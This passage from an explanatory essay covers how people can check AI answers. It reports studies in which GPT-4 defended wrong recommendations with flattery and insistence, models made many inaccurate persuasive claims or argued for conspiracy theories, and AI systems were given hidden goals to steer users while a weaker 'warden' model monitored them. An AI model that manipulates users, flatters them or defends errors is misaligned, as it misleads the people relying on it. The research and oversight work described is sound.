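2. When consultants pressed it further, its replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and transparency. The conclusion stayed the same.
3. If they still objected, its replies drew on a wider range of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user.

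The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

Accounts of the study differ on its size. Stackpole (2026), writing for *Harvard Business Review*, gives the number of consultants as 244, the same number as in a companion study described in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026). The 72 were probably the members of this larger group who tried to validate GPT-4's answers. This would also fit the number of prompts. The task lasted at most an hour, so if 72 people had sent all 4,339 prompts, each would have sent about 60, or one a minute. Among 244 people, that would be about 18 each.

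The logs show what GPT-4 wrote but are weaker evidence of why. The researchers counted apologies and displays of calculation as appeals to credibility, and data-driven comparisons as appeals to logic. An honest analyst would do much the same if a client asked for a justification, and would be right to stand firm if the client's objection was mistaken. These replies are harmful mainly when the recommendation is wrong and the user accepts it.

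Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, similarly objects that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task has a correct answer. Downes adds that a business student might also defend their approach against a professor, and that a language model asked to validate its answer imitates how people respond to that request. The researchers scored each recommendation as right or wrong, which partly answers the doubt about a correct answer. But the company is fictitious, so nobody can see which brand would have grown, and the correct answer is the one the task's designers thought the evidence supported.

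The companion study suggests that GPT-4 misled some consultants. Of the 244 consultants, about 60 percent worked in constant dialogue with it, 27 percent handed it almost the whole task, and 14 percent used it only for selected parts. The selective users recommended the correct brand most often. Those in constant dialogue sometimes asked GPT-4 to check its work and then accepted its confident justification of a wrong answer. However, there were only about 34 selective users, and because the consultants chose how to use the AI, these users may already have been better at the task.

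Other research has found that models give in too easily. Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, cite work by Anthropic showing that leading AI assistants can favour answers that match a user's views over more truthful ones, and a study in which 11 models approved of users' actions substantially more often than people did. If a user objects to a correct answer, a model may therefore apologise and give a wrong one. Newer models may make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but users still need to know whether a model is more likely to back down when it is wrong than when it is right.

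### Why more argument is persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured what makes a model's arguments effective. In three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain talked with language models instructed to persuade them of a political position. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values.

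Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

But the facts were often wrong. When the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to supply facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. With the combinations of model, training and instructions that they estimated to be most persuasive, the AI made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and 30 percent were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, with 16 percent inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation with the most persuasive combinations, compared with about one on average.

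The inaccuracy seems to have been a side effect. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many facts may run out of accurate ones.

Several of the same researchers later compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled human persuaders (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). They recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, and the most persuasive members of the public, whom they found through a tournament. Everyone argued by text, and the best performers could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions compared with a non-political chat.

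| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | The AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to a similar speed and length, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Speed, length and the number of claims all changed together, so the result does not show which mattered most.

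The AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers did. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave 7 pence more.

People were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also associated with a feeling of having learned a lot, as strongly as accurate ones were. These impressions are a poor basis for judging a chatbot's defence, because someone who asks it for more reasons will usually get more factual claims, and may find them convincing whether or not they are true.

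In the persuasion experiments, the models had instructions to persuade, whereas a user who asks an AI for its reasons may get a balanced reply. The topics were mostly political opinions, and someone who changes their mind after hearing good evidence has not made a mistake. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they contacted people again five to ten months later. This is reassuring about elections that are months away, but it doesn't help a user who signs a contract the same afternoon they ask the AI about it.

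Models can also argue persuasively for false claims. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. The AI could persuade people to believe the conspiracy theory. If a model can argue convincingly for either side, its persuasiveness is weak evidence that it is right.

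Earlier work on fact-checking found the same weakness in single explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues (2024) asked 80 people to judge claims using either AI explanations or a search engine. People who read the explanations were faster than those who searched and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. They did so less when the AI explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false, but they still did not do significantly better than with a search engine. The models are now out of date, and better ones would mislead people less often, but people who read only the explanation would still have no independent way to notice when it is wrong.

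### A second AI that warns the user

Ferrazzi and Smith recommend checking important work outside the original conversation, with a new session, a second model or another reviewer. In a new session, the model has no earlier answer to defend, although it may repeat the same mistake. A second AI could also watch the conversation and warn the user about manipulation.

A general warning may not be enough to make AI messages less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Labelling messages about public policy as AI-generated did not reduce their persuasiveness, even though most participants believed the labels. The labels did not indicate whether any particular argument was wrong.

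Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested more specific warnings with 120 people. Each participant made four decisions with an AI's help: which candidate to hire, which investment fund to choose, which business strategy to present to a board, and which files to let a coding agent use. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate or buy a fund with a high broker's fee. For half of the participants, a second, weaker model, the warden, read the conversation and sent them private advice when it detected manipulation. The warden could not block the first AI's messages.

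Participants made the choice that the manipulative AI steered them toward 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one. The rate fell by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for the files, 38 for the business strategy and 19 for hiring, though the drop for hiring was not statistically significant. Some participants would presumably have made the bad choice without any manipulation, so the 65.4 percent overstates the AI's influence, but the comparison between people with and without a warden doesn't have this problem.

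The warden also made people reject good advice. When the first AI was honest, 8.6 percentage points fewer participants made the right decision with a warden. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. In the investment task, it treated honest advice to maximise expected returns as suspicious and encouraged some people's worries about the worst case. However, some decisions counted as wrong were not real losses, because participants who refused a coding agent access to a folder usually offered to share specific files instead.

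Whether a warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. Half of the conversations in the experiment were manipulative. At the measured rates, a warden prevents 35 bad decisions in every 100 manipulative conversations and causes 8.6 in every 100 honest ones. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, a warden does more good than harm only when more than about 20 percent of conversations are manipulative. If giving in to manipulation is ten times as harmful as rejecting honest advice, the threshold falls to about 2.4 percent. A warden could therefore help someone who gives an unfamiliar agent access to their files but get in the way when they ask for a recipe.

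Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated interactions in which a language model played the user. Wardens cut the rate of successful manipulation by capable models from 34.7 to 12.3 percent. Even wardens much weaker than the manipulator reduced it by an average of 21.2 percentage points. This is encouraging for scalable oversight because it suggests that spotting manipulation takes less ability than carrying it out. But language models are imperfect substitutes for people, and a manipulator trained to avoid a warden's attention might succeed more often.

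A warden of this kind would probably have helped the consultants less. It looks for signs that an AI is steering the user, while GPT-4 had no hidden goal and gave some wrong answers. A warden might have pointed out the flattery and the repeated conclusion, but it would have needed to analyse the brands itself to know whether the conclusion was wrong. The consultants would then have had two AI opinions to choose between.

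Participants in the human trial could also compare the warden's advice with other information, including the candidates' profiles and the funds' possible returns. Someone who asks an AI about an unfamiliar illness may have nothing to compare a warning with, and may reject sound advice because a second AI has cast doubt on the first. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, so its false alarms could be persuasive too.

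### Asking for something to check

Some questions invite an AI to argue, and others lead to evidence outside the conversation. These invented examples show the difference.

| The AI's claim | A question that invites argument | A question that leads to a check |
|---|---|---|
| "This brand has grown fastest." | "Why are you so confident?" | "Which cells of the spreadsheet did you use, and what is the formula?" |
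| "You can deduct this expense from your tax." | "Are you sure?" | "Which rule allows it, and where can I read it?" |
| "This program handles every date correctly." | "Can you explain why it works?" | "Which dates are most likely to make it fail?" |

The user can recalculate the growth rate, read the tax rule or run the program with the difficult dates. A wrong answer is more likely than a right one to fail such a check, however well the AI defends it. Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* gives a similar example. The consultants who used GPT-4 selectively asked it for the formula for compound annual growth rate, which anyone can look up and apply to the company's figures.

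These questions help only if the user checks the answers. The persuasive claims in the political experiments could be fact-checked too, but people reading 300-word replies are unlikely to look up 37 claims. An exact figure or a reference to a tax rule can make an answer more convincing to someone who never opens the source. Users therefore get better evidence from checking one claim than from being given 20 checkable claims and checking none.

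The user also needs to choose what to check. If the AI chooses, it may offer facts that are true but irrelevant, or leave out facts that count against its claim. For example, a brand's sales may have grown as the AI says while its costs grew faster. A consultant who asked only for evidence in the brand's favour would find every figure correct and still recommend the wrong investment. The consultant would learn more by asking which figures would differ if another brand were the better choice, then checking those.

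For some claims, there is nothing to look up, calculate or run. If an AI says that a job someone turned down would have made them miserable, they can ask about the usual hours or how many people leave within a year and check the answers, but those facts would show what the job is like for other people. If they ask again how the AI knows that they themselves would have been miserable, the AI can only give more arguments.

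## Which checking habits help people who lack the expertise?

An AI that defends its answers mostly gives its users more arguments, which Goldman's novice is badly placed to judge. But novices can still decide where else to look, when to read the AI's answer and what to compare it with. Some of these habits need less knowledge of the subject than others.

### Leaving the source

To judge an unfamiliar website, professional fact-checkers look at it briefly, then open new browser tabs to find out who runs it and what others say about it. This is called lateral reading. For *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites while thinking aloud.

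In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has perhaps 200 to 500 members and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Both sites have official-looking logos. Participants had up to five minutes for each site and could visit any other website.

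Raters gave two points for a correct and specific description of an organisation, one for a vague description and none for a wrong one. The fact-checkers averaged 2.0 points for their descriptions of the College, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16. Every fact-checker considered the Academy more reliable, but most students chose the College. One fact-checker left the College's site after eight seconds, searched for its name, and learned about the split on Wikipedia before returning to read the article.

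Historians are trained to ask where a document comes from, so their low scores suggest that care and education are not enough. But the study compared people in different jobs, and the fact-checkers may have known more about advocacy groups. A classroom trial described by Edutopia is better evidence that the habit itself helps. Half of the students had six 50-minute lessons in lateral reading, while the other half had their usual government classes. Over three months, scores for judging online information rose by 71 percent in the first group and 25 percent in the second. These are relative gains, so they don't show how high the final scores were. For example, going from 2 points out of 10 to 3.4 is a gain of 70 percent.

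With a chatbot, lateral reading means looking up the claim outside the chat, and links can help people do this. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta. Explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers whether they were right or wrong, while clickable sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

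Reading an AI's explanation is a poor substitute for checking its answer outside the chat. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people accepted more of an AI's answers when they had an AI-written explanation than when they had only the source document. They trusted the explanation no more than the document, but the explanation still increased their trust in the AI that had answered.

Looking something up can also mislead readers who don't ask who wrote the page. In 2010 the *Washington Post* reported that a Virginia history textbook for fourth-graders claimed that thousands of African Americans had fought for the Confederacy. No evidence supports this. The textbook's author had done her research online, and one of her sources was the Sons of Confederate Veterans website. A persuasive source could go further and fill the web with pages that support its claim. If a claim is new or secret,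 like the December cryptography findings, readers may find only the claimants' own statements and other people's repetitions of them.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People who write down their own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. In a 2021 study of 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways to make users think before accepting an AI's suggestion: making them wait for it and making them click to see it. People relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were simply shown suggestions and explanations. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others. Zhou found in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) that AI judges also become more reliable when they answer first.

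The results of a more demanding trial were less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they estimated how likely each of two possible answers was to be right, then read GPT-4's answer, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final probability.

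Researching GPT-4's answers made participants more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. This also happened with later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Participants were right about 74 percent of the time and GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time, so they would have done just as well by accepting everything it said. Even a wrong answer can contain many true details, and Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they confirmed any part of GPT-4's argument.

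Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The questions did not improve their accuracy, and experts thought only about 40 percent of them were likely to lead a novice in a useful direction.

This trial shows that answering first is not enough to protect people from a wrong answer. Everyone in it gave an initial answer, so it did not test whether they would have done worse without one.

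A novice's first answer may contain too little information to help them judge the AI's. In another experiment by the same researchers, with 192 people and similar questions, unaided guesses were right 55 percent of the time. Suppose an AI is right on 75 percent of 1,000 such questions and its mistakes are unrelated to the person's. The AI will be right and the person wrong on about 338 questions, and the reverse will happen on about 138. The AI is right 71 percent of the time when they disagree, compared with 79 percent when they agree, so a disagreement gives the person little reason to change their mind about the AI's answer.

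Doing the research before looking at the AI's answer could make the comparison much more useful. Ten other people in the trial used only web search and were right 73 percent of the time on average. On the same assumptions, an AI that agreed with such a person would be right 89 percent of the time, and one that disagreed would be right only 53 percent of the time. A disagreement would be a good reason to get help. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because questions that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. The ten people's accuracy also ranged from 50 to 90 percent, and 20 minutes is a long time to spend on one question.

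People who already know something about the subject get this benefit without doing the research. An earlier study found that people working with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found signs that people had answered the factual questions they knew and accepted the AI's answers to the rest. This works only while people know things the AI does not. It can also lead people to reject the AI's correct answer because they are confident in a wrong one.

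### Mixing in questions with known answers

Someone who wants an AI's help with this year's tax return could also ask about last year's, which an accountant has already checked. The old questions should look like the new ones and be mixed in at random, so that the AI can't easily tell which answers the user knows and do better only on those. The user then counts the mistakes on the old questions.

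A test of 20 independent questions quickly exposes a very poor source. An AI that is wrong 30 percent of the time has less than one chance in 1,000 of getting them all right. But an AI that is wrong 5 percent of the time will get a perfect score in about 36 percent of such tests. After a perfect score, the user can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate on questions of this kind is below about 14 percent.

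The result of testing an AI on questions with known answers applies only to similar questions. An AI that knows the ordinary tax rules may be wrong about an unusual foreign pension. Questions with known answers are also often easier, because someone has already managed to answer them. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes similar problems with testing an AI's forecasts on past events. The AI may have learned the outcomes from its training data, or there may be no suitable past events, as with questions about pandemics before 2020.

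Asking questions whose answers the user already knows reveals even less about honesty. Suppose two financial advisers are equally knowledgeable. One is always honest, but when nobody can check the advice, the other recommends funds that pay it a commission. Both will correctly explain compound interest and last year's tax rates. They are equally likely to pass, so by Bayes' theorem, passing doesn't change the odds that an adviser is honest, however many such questions the user asks. The user would need to check some of the answers that the adviser expected nobody to check.

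### Looking for contradictions

Some answers cannot all be right, whatever the truth is. Paleka and colleagues use the example of an AI that gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 percent chance of winning the same presidential election. Someone who believed both forecasts should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the Democrats win, and 60 cents for a similar ticket on the Republicans. Together the tickets would cost $1.20 and pay back at most $1. People can see that at least one forecast is wrong without knowing anything about politics, although the contradiction doesn't show which.

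Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. A tester asks questions whose true answers must be related by a known rule, then looks for answers that break it. The table shows how often GPT-4's forecasts seriously broke four such rules, by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Example | Serious violations |
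|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. | Women will or will not hold more than half of US Senate seats in 2035. | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change its answer. | A banana variety's share of exports will "fall below" or "drop under" 50%. | 12.5% |
| Some quantities can move in only one direction. | The men's 100-metre world record cannot get slower. | 16.0% |
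| The chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of B times the chance of A given B. | A and B are two related future events. | 58.8% |

Checking whether a system's answers are consistent can expose mistakes even when the system is far better than any human. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, on positions where rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game. In 0.09 percent of 200,000 positions, its evaluations of the original and altered boards differed by more than half a point on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). An amateur who could neither beat the program nor work out the right evaluation could still see that at least one of the two was wrong.

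Models newer than GPT-4 still contradict themselves, especially when people ask each question in a separate chat. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for probabilities in 30 sets of linked questions. With each question in its own chat, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were in the same chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in 10 percent of the sets and Gemma 4 in one of the 30. Within one chat, a model can use its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent, so people are more likely to find contradictions if they start a new chat for each question.

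Contradictions between chats are so common that a small one is a poor reason to reject an answer. A forecaster that gives an event a 48 percent chance one day and a 50 percent chance the next may still be useful. Paleka and colleagues counted a pair of forecasts as a failure only if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50 percent chance of happening and a 60 percent chance of not happening.

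People who know little about a subject can still use contradictions to judge an AI's answers. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on those answers less than on the other wrong ones. With only three examples, something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. Recchia and colleagues gave each of 192 people one question that the AI had got wrong beforehand, and 72 of them still answered it correctly. In 40 of those 72 conversations, the person got the AI to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies to different questions, or did both.

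Stable answers are also more likely to be right, but how much more likely depends on the subject. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put an irrelevant sentence before each question, such as a remark about tourists visiting a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They collected 30 answers with such additions and 30 without. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one was more stable about 92 percent of the time for simple arithmetic problems, 82 percent for short factual questions and 60 percent for school statistics. Chance would give 50 percent. Asking the models how confident they were was at best slightly better than chance on all six sets of questions.

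Few users will ask a question 60 times. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) tested showing people ten GPT-4 answers at once and found no significant effect on trust, though it had only 19 participants. Some participants took agreement among the answers as a sign of accuracy, and one thought that differing answers showed how much the model knew.

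One of the questions, a puzzle about which of three people has an elder brother, showed why agreement can mislead. The puzzle stated that one of the three, Keira, was the oldest in her family. In the example that Swoopes and colleagues print, eight of the ten answers began by naming Keira. A user who went with the majority would have been wrong, but one who read the reasoning could have noticed that several answers also said her brother must be younger.

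Consistent answers can all be wrong. If an AI mistakenly believes that a medicine is safe to take with alcohol, it may say so however the patient words the question. A careful liar can also give consistent answers. A forecaster who gives every event a 50 percent chance passes the checks on opposites and rewording without knowing anything about the events, much like the uninformed experts in the theory of testing.

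Experiments confirm that making forecasts more consistent does not always make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent models tended to forecast better, partly because better models are better at both. But when they adjusted one model's forecasts to remove contradictions, its accuracy did not reliably improve. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to remove contradictions from the forecasts of a system that combined GPT-5.1 with news searches. One method removed every measured contradiction but made the Brier score 4 percent worse. Another used a model trained to reconcile the forecasts by reading the reasoning behind them. It removed most of the contradictions and improved the score by 9 percent, but the improvement was only about 3 percent when the model was not given the reasoning.

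### Consulting a second source

A second opinion is most useful when it comes from a source that would not make the same mistakes. Suppose two AI systems answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each gets 800 right. If their mistakes are independent, both will be right on 640 questions (1,000 × 0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 40 (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2), so when they agree, they are right 94 percent of the time.

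Now suppose half of each system's 200 mistakes come from a shared source, such as the same misleading web page. Both systems are then wrong on those 100 questions. On the other 900, each makes 100 mistakes of its own, and these overlap by chance on about 11 questions.

| The two systems' mistakes | Both right | Both wrong | Share of agreements that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 640 | 40 | 94% |
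| Half shared | 711 | 111 | 86% |
| All shared | 800 | 200 | 80% |

When two AI systems share mistakes, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. If they make all the same mistakes, asking both gives the user the same 80 percent chance of a correct answer as asking only the first.

Adding more sources of the same kind doesn't solve this. If five systems with independent mistakes all agree, they are right 99.9 percent of the time. But if half of each system's mistakes are shared by all five, their unanimous answers are right only 83 percent of the time, which is less often than when just two such systems agree. This is because the systems always agree when they share a mistake, but they agree on a right answer only if none of them makes a separate mistake.

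Asking the same AI again can remove some random mistakes, but not a mistake that the AI makes every time. Yuan and colleagues found that averaging ten runs of their forecaster improved its Brier score by about 7 percent.

Users should therefore ask what each source relied on before counting how many agree. Two chatbots that cite the same blog post amount to one source for that claim, while a chatbot and a tax office's guidance are closer to two. Users should also question the second source without showing it the first one's answer, since a chatbot asked to confirm a claim may go along with it. They should choose the second source themselves, because a persuasive source can undermine these checks by recommending others that depend on it. Even then, a novice may be unable to tell whether two experts learned the same mistake from the same textbook.

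### The habits compared

| Habit | What it can detect | What it misses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the source and see what others say | Unreliable organisations and claims that others have already refuted | New or secret claims, and errors that other pages repeat | Fairly strong for websites, with a large difference between groups and a classroom trial. Weaker for AI answers, though links helped in one experiment. |
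| Answer before seeing the AI's answer | Conflicts with what the person already knows or has found out | Errors on subjects the person knows nothing about | Mixed. Prompts that force reflection reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but people who had answered first still became more confident in wrong answers. |
| Mix in questions with known answers | Frequent mistakes on similar questions | Rare mistakes, mistakes on different kinds of question, and dishonesty where nobody can check | Strong in theory for similar questions, but none for honesty. |
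| Look for contradictions | Sets of answers that cannot all be right | Errors that the source makes consistently | Strong for showing that an error exists. Stability is a good sign of accuracy in some subjects and a weak one in others. |
| Consult a second source | Mistakes that only one source makes | Mistakes that both sources share | Strong in theory if the sources are independent, which a novice often cannot confirm. |

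## Can a person verify a claim by checking small parts of it?

Someone who checks one of an AI's 20 claims usually learns little about the other 19. But a few small checks can sometimes settle a much larger claim, if the person picks them at random and a false claim would probably fail them. Computer scientists have studied interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying, and have worked out when such checks are possible.

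### Interactive proofs

Mathew (2011) introduces the idea with a colour-blind person who has a red apple and a green apple that are otherwise identical. A friend says that the colours differ. To test this, the colour-blind person can hold the apples behind their back, secretly toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, show them again, and ask whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the friend will always know; otherwise the friend can only guess, and has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right ten times in a row.

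The colour-blind person never sees the difference between the apples but knows whether they swapped them, because they flipped a coin to decide. The coin flip gives them a known answer to check against, whereas researchers who tested mediums needed facts about the sitters' lives to compare with the readings.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* introduced interactive proofs in 1985. These proofs must be sound, meaning that the verifier will rarely accept a false claim, whatever the prover does. They must also be complete, meaning that an honest prover can nearly always get the verifier to accept a true claim.

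The same method works in mathematics. Suppose a prover claims that two networks of 20 points are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. There are about 2.4 quintillion relabellings, too many to try. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which network it came from. If the two networks are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so the prover has to guess. The textbook *Cryptography* gives the chance of fooling the verifier in all *n* rounds as 2⁻ⁿ, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds.

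The verifier's random choice gives this protection however clever or persuasive the prover is. If the colour-blind person swapped the apples every second time, the friend could learn the pattern. Zuleger points out that a prover can predict every question from a verifier who doesn't choose at random. The prover could then write out the whole conversation in advance, so asking questions would achieve no more than reading a written proof.

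Adi Shamir later proved that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the verifier would take far too long to solve it. But the problem must be stated exactly, and the verifier must not make mistakes.

### Allowing for human mistakes

People make mistakes, and an honest AI may give a poor answer to a fair question. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for both. In its protocol, the AI makes a fixed claim, and the person asks for details and checks them. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed. If the person runs out of time first, they also reject the claim, although this doesn't show that it is false.

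A check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it. Suppose a false claim would pass each check with probability at most *q*. The person keeps an evidence score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1/*q* after each pass. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim to 5 percent, the person accepts the claim only when the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

If the person carries out each check correctly with probability at least *c*, then in the worst case every mistake lets a false claim through. This raises the chance of a false claim passing from *q* to 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), so each pass adds less to the score.

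Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees:

- The chance of accepting a false claim never exceeds the chosen limit, even if the AI adapts its answers to everything the person has asked.
- The chance of accepting a true claim is at least *ac* multiplied by itself once for every round needed, where *a* is the chance that the AI answers a question adequately. (The formula also allows *a* and *c* to change from round to round.)

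Only the second guarantee depends on the AI being honest, because any AI can get a true claim rejected by answering badly. Both guarantees depend on *c*, which is hard to establish because it must hold even if the AI presents accurate records confusingly. Testing how well people do with a helpful AI would therefore not be enough.

### Checking a conference schedule

Zhang and colleagues use the example of an AI that proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Before asking any questions, the organiser lists everything that must be true for the claim to hold, such as that a speaker named Lee can attend both of their sessions. The organiser then repeatedly picks a requirement at random and checks whether the schedule meets it, using the original records. If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15, the schedule fails that check whatever the AI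 says.

Suppose a schedule must meet 20 requirements, and a bad schedule breaks at least one of them. Checking one requirement at random then has at least a 5 percent chance of exposing a bad schedule. After 59 independent checks, a bad schedule would go undetected at most 4.8 percent of the time (0.95⁵⁹).

If the organiser performs each check correctly only 99 percent of the time, the formula requires 60 checks. If every mistake looks like a conflict, a good schedule passes all 60 checks 0.99⁶⁰ of the time, or about 55 percent, so the organiser would reject nearly half of the good schedules. The table shows how easier or more informative checks would help, assuming that the AI always answers adequately.

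| Share of requirements that a bad schedule breaks | Checks done correctly | Checks needed | Good schedules that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 59 | 100% |
| 5% | 99% | 60 | 55% |
| 5% | 99.9% | 59 | 94% |
| 25% | 99% | 11 | 90% |
| 50% | 99% | 5 | 95% |

The organiser could also recheck any apparent conflict before rejecting the schedule. If mistakes on the two looks are independent, a false alarm will occur on both in only one of every 10,000 checks. Sixty checks are still enough to keep false acceptance below 5 percent, and more than 99 percent of good schedules pass. Rejecting a claim after one apparent failure is therefore needlessly strict when a second look takes little effort.

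Random draws waste effort on requirements the organiser has already checked, so with only 20 requirements it would be better still to check each one once. An organiser who is right 99 percent of the time would then accept a bad schedule at most 1 percent of the time, and 82 percent of good schedules would pass even without rechecking.

Random checks are more useful when the list is long and a false claim would break many of the requirements. If a bad plan breaks 5 percent of a million requirements, 59 perfect checks are still enough. But Zhang and colleagues calculate that an organiser who is right 90 percent of the time would need 332 random checks if a schedule with 100 requirements had a single conflict. If only one question in five is random and the organiser uses the rest to follow up suspicions, the total rises to 1,663 questions. The follow-up questions may find a conflict, but they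 don't count toward the guarantee, because the AI's answers could have steered the organiser away from the problem.

Some mathematical methods make one small error show up in many places. Suppose an AI multiplies two 20 × 20 tables of numbers (matrices) and gets one of the 400 entries wrong. Someone who recalculated one entry at random would have a 1 in 400 chance of finding the mistake. Freivalds' check instead multiplies the matrices by a random column of zeros and ones, and exposes a wrong answer at least half the time.

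In an example by Zhang and colleagues, five such checks accept a wrong answer at most 3.3 percent of the time and a right one at least 91 percent of the time. Doing the whole multiplication once, with the same total effort, accepts a wrong answer 6.2 percent of the time and a right one 94 percent of the time. That misses their target of 5 percent for accepting wrong answers. But they assumed how hard each task is for a person, and if they halve the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication, it meets both of their targets too. Small checks are worthwhile only if people find them much easier than the full multiplication, and nobody has yet tested that for this protocol.

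### AI models in place of people

The simulations that accompany the theory used AI models, not people. One model answered multiple-choice questions, and another questioned it and decided whether to accept the answer. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is even harder. The table shows how often the second model accepted the first model's initial answer unchanged.

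| Questions | Answering and questioning models | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 57% | 3 of 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 37% |

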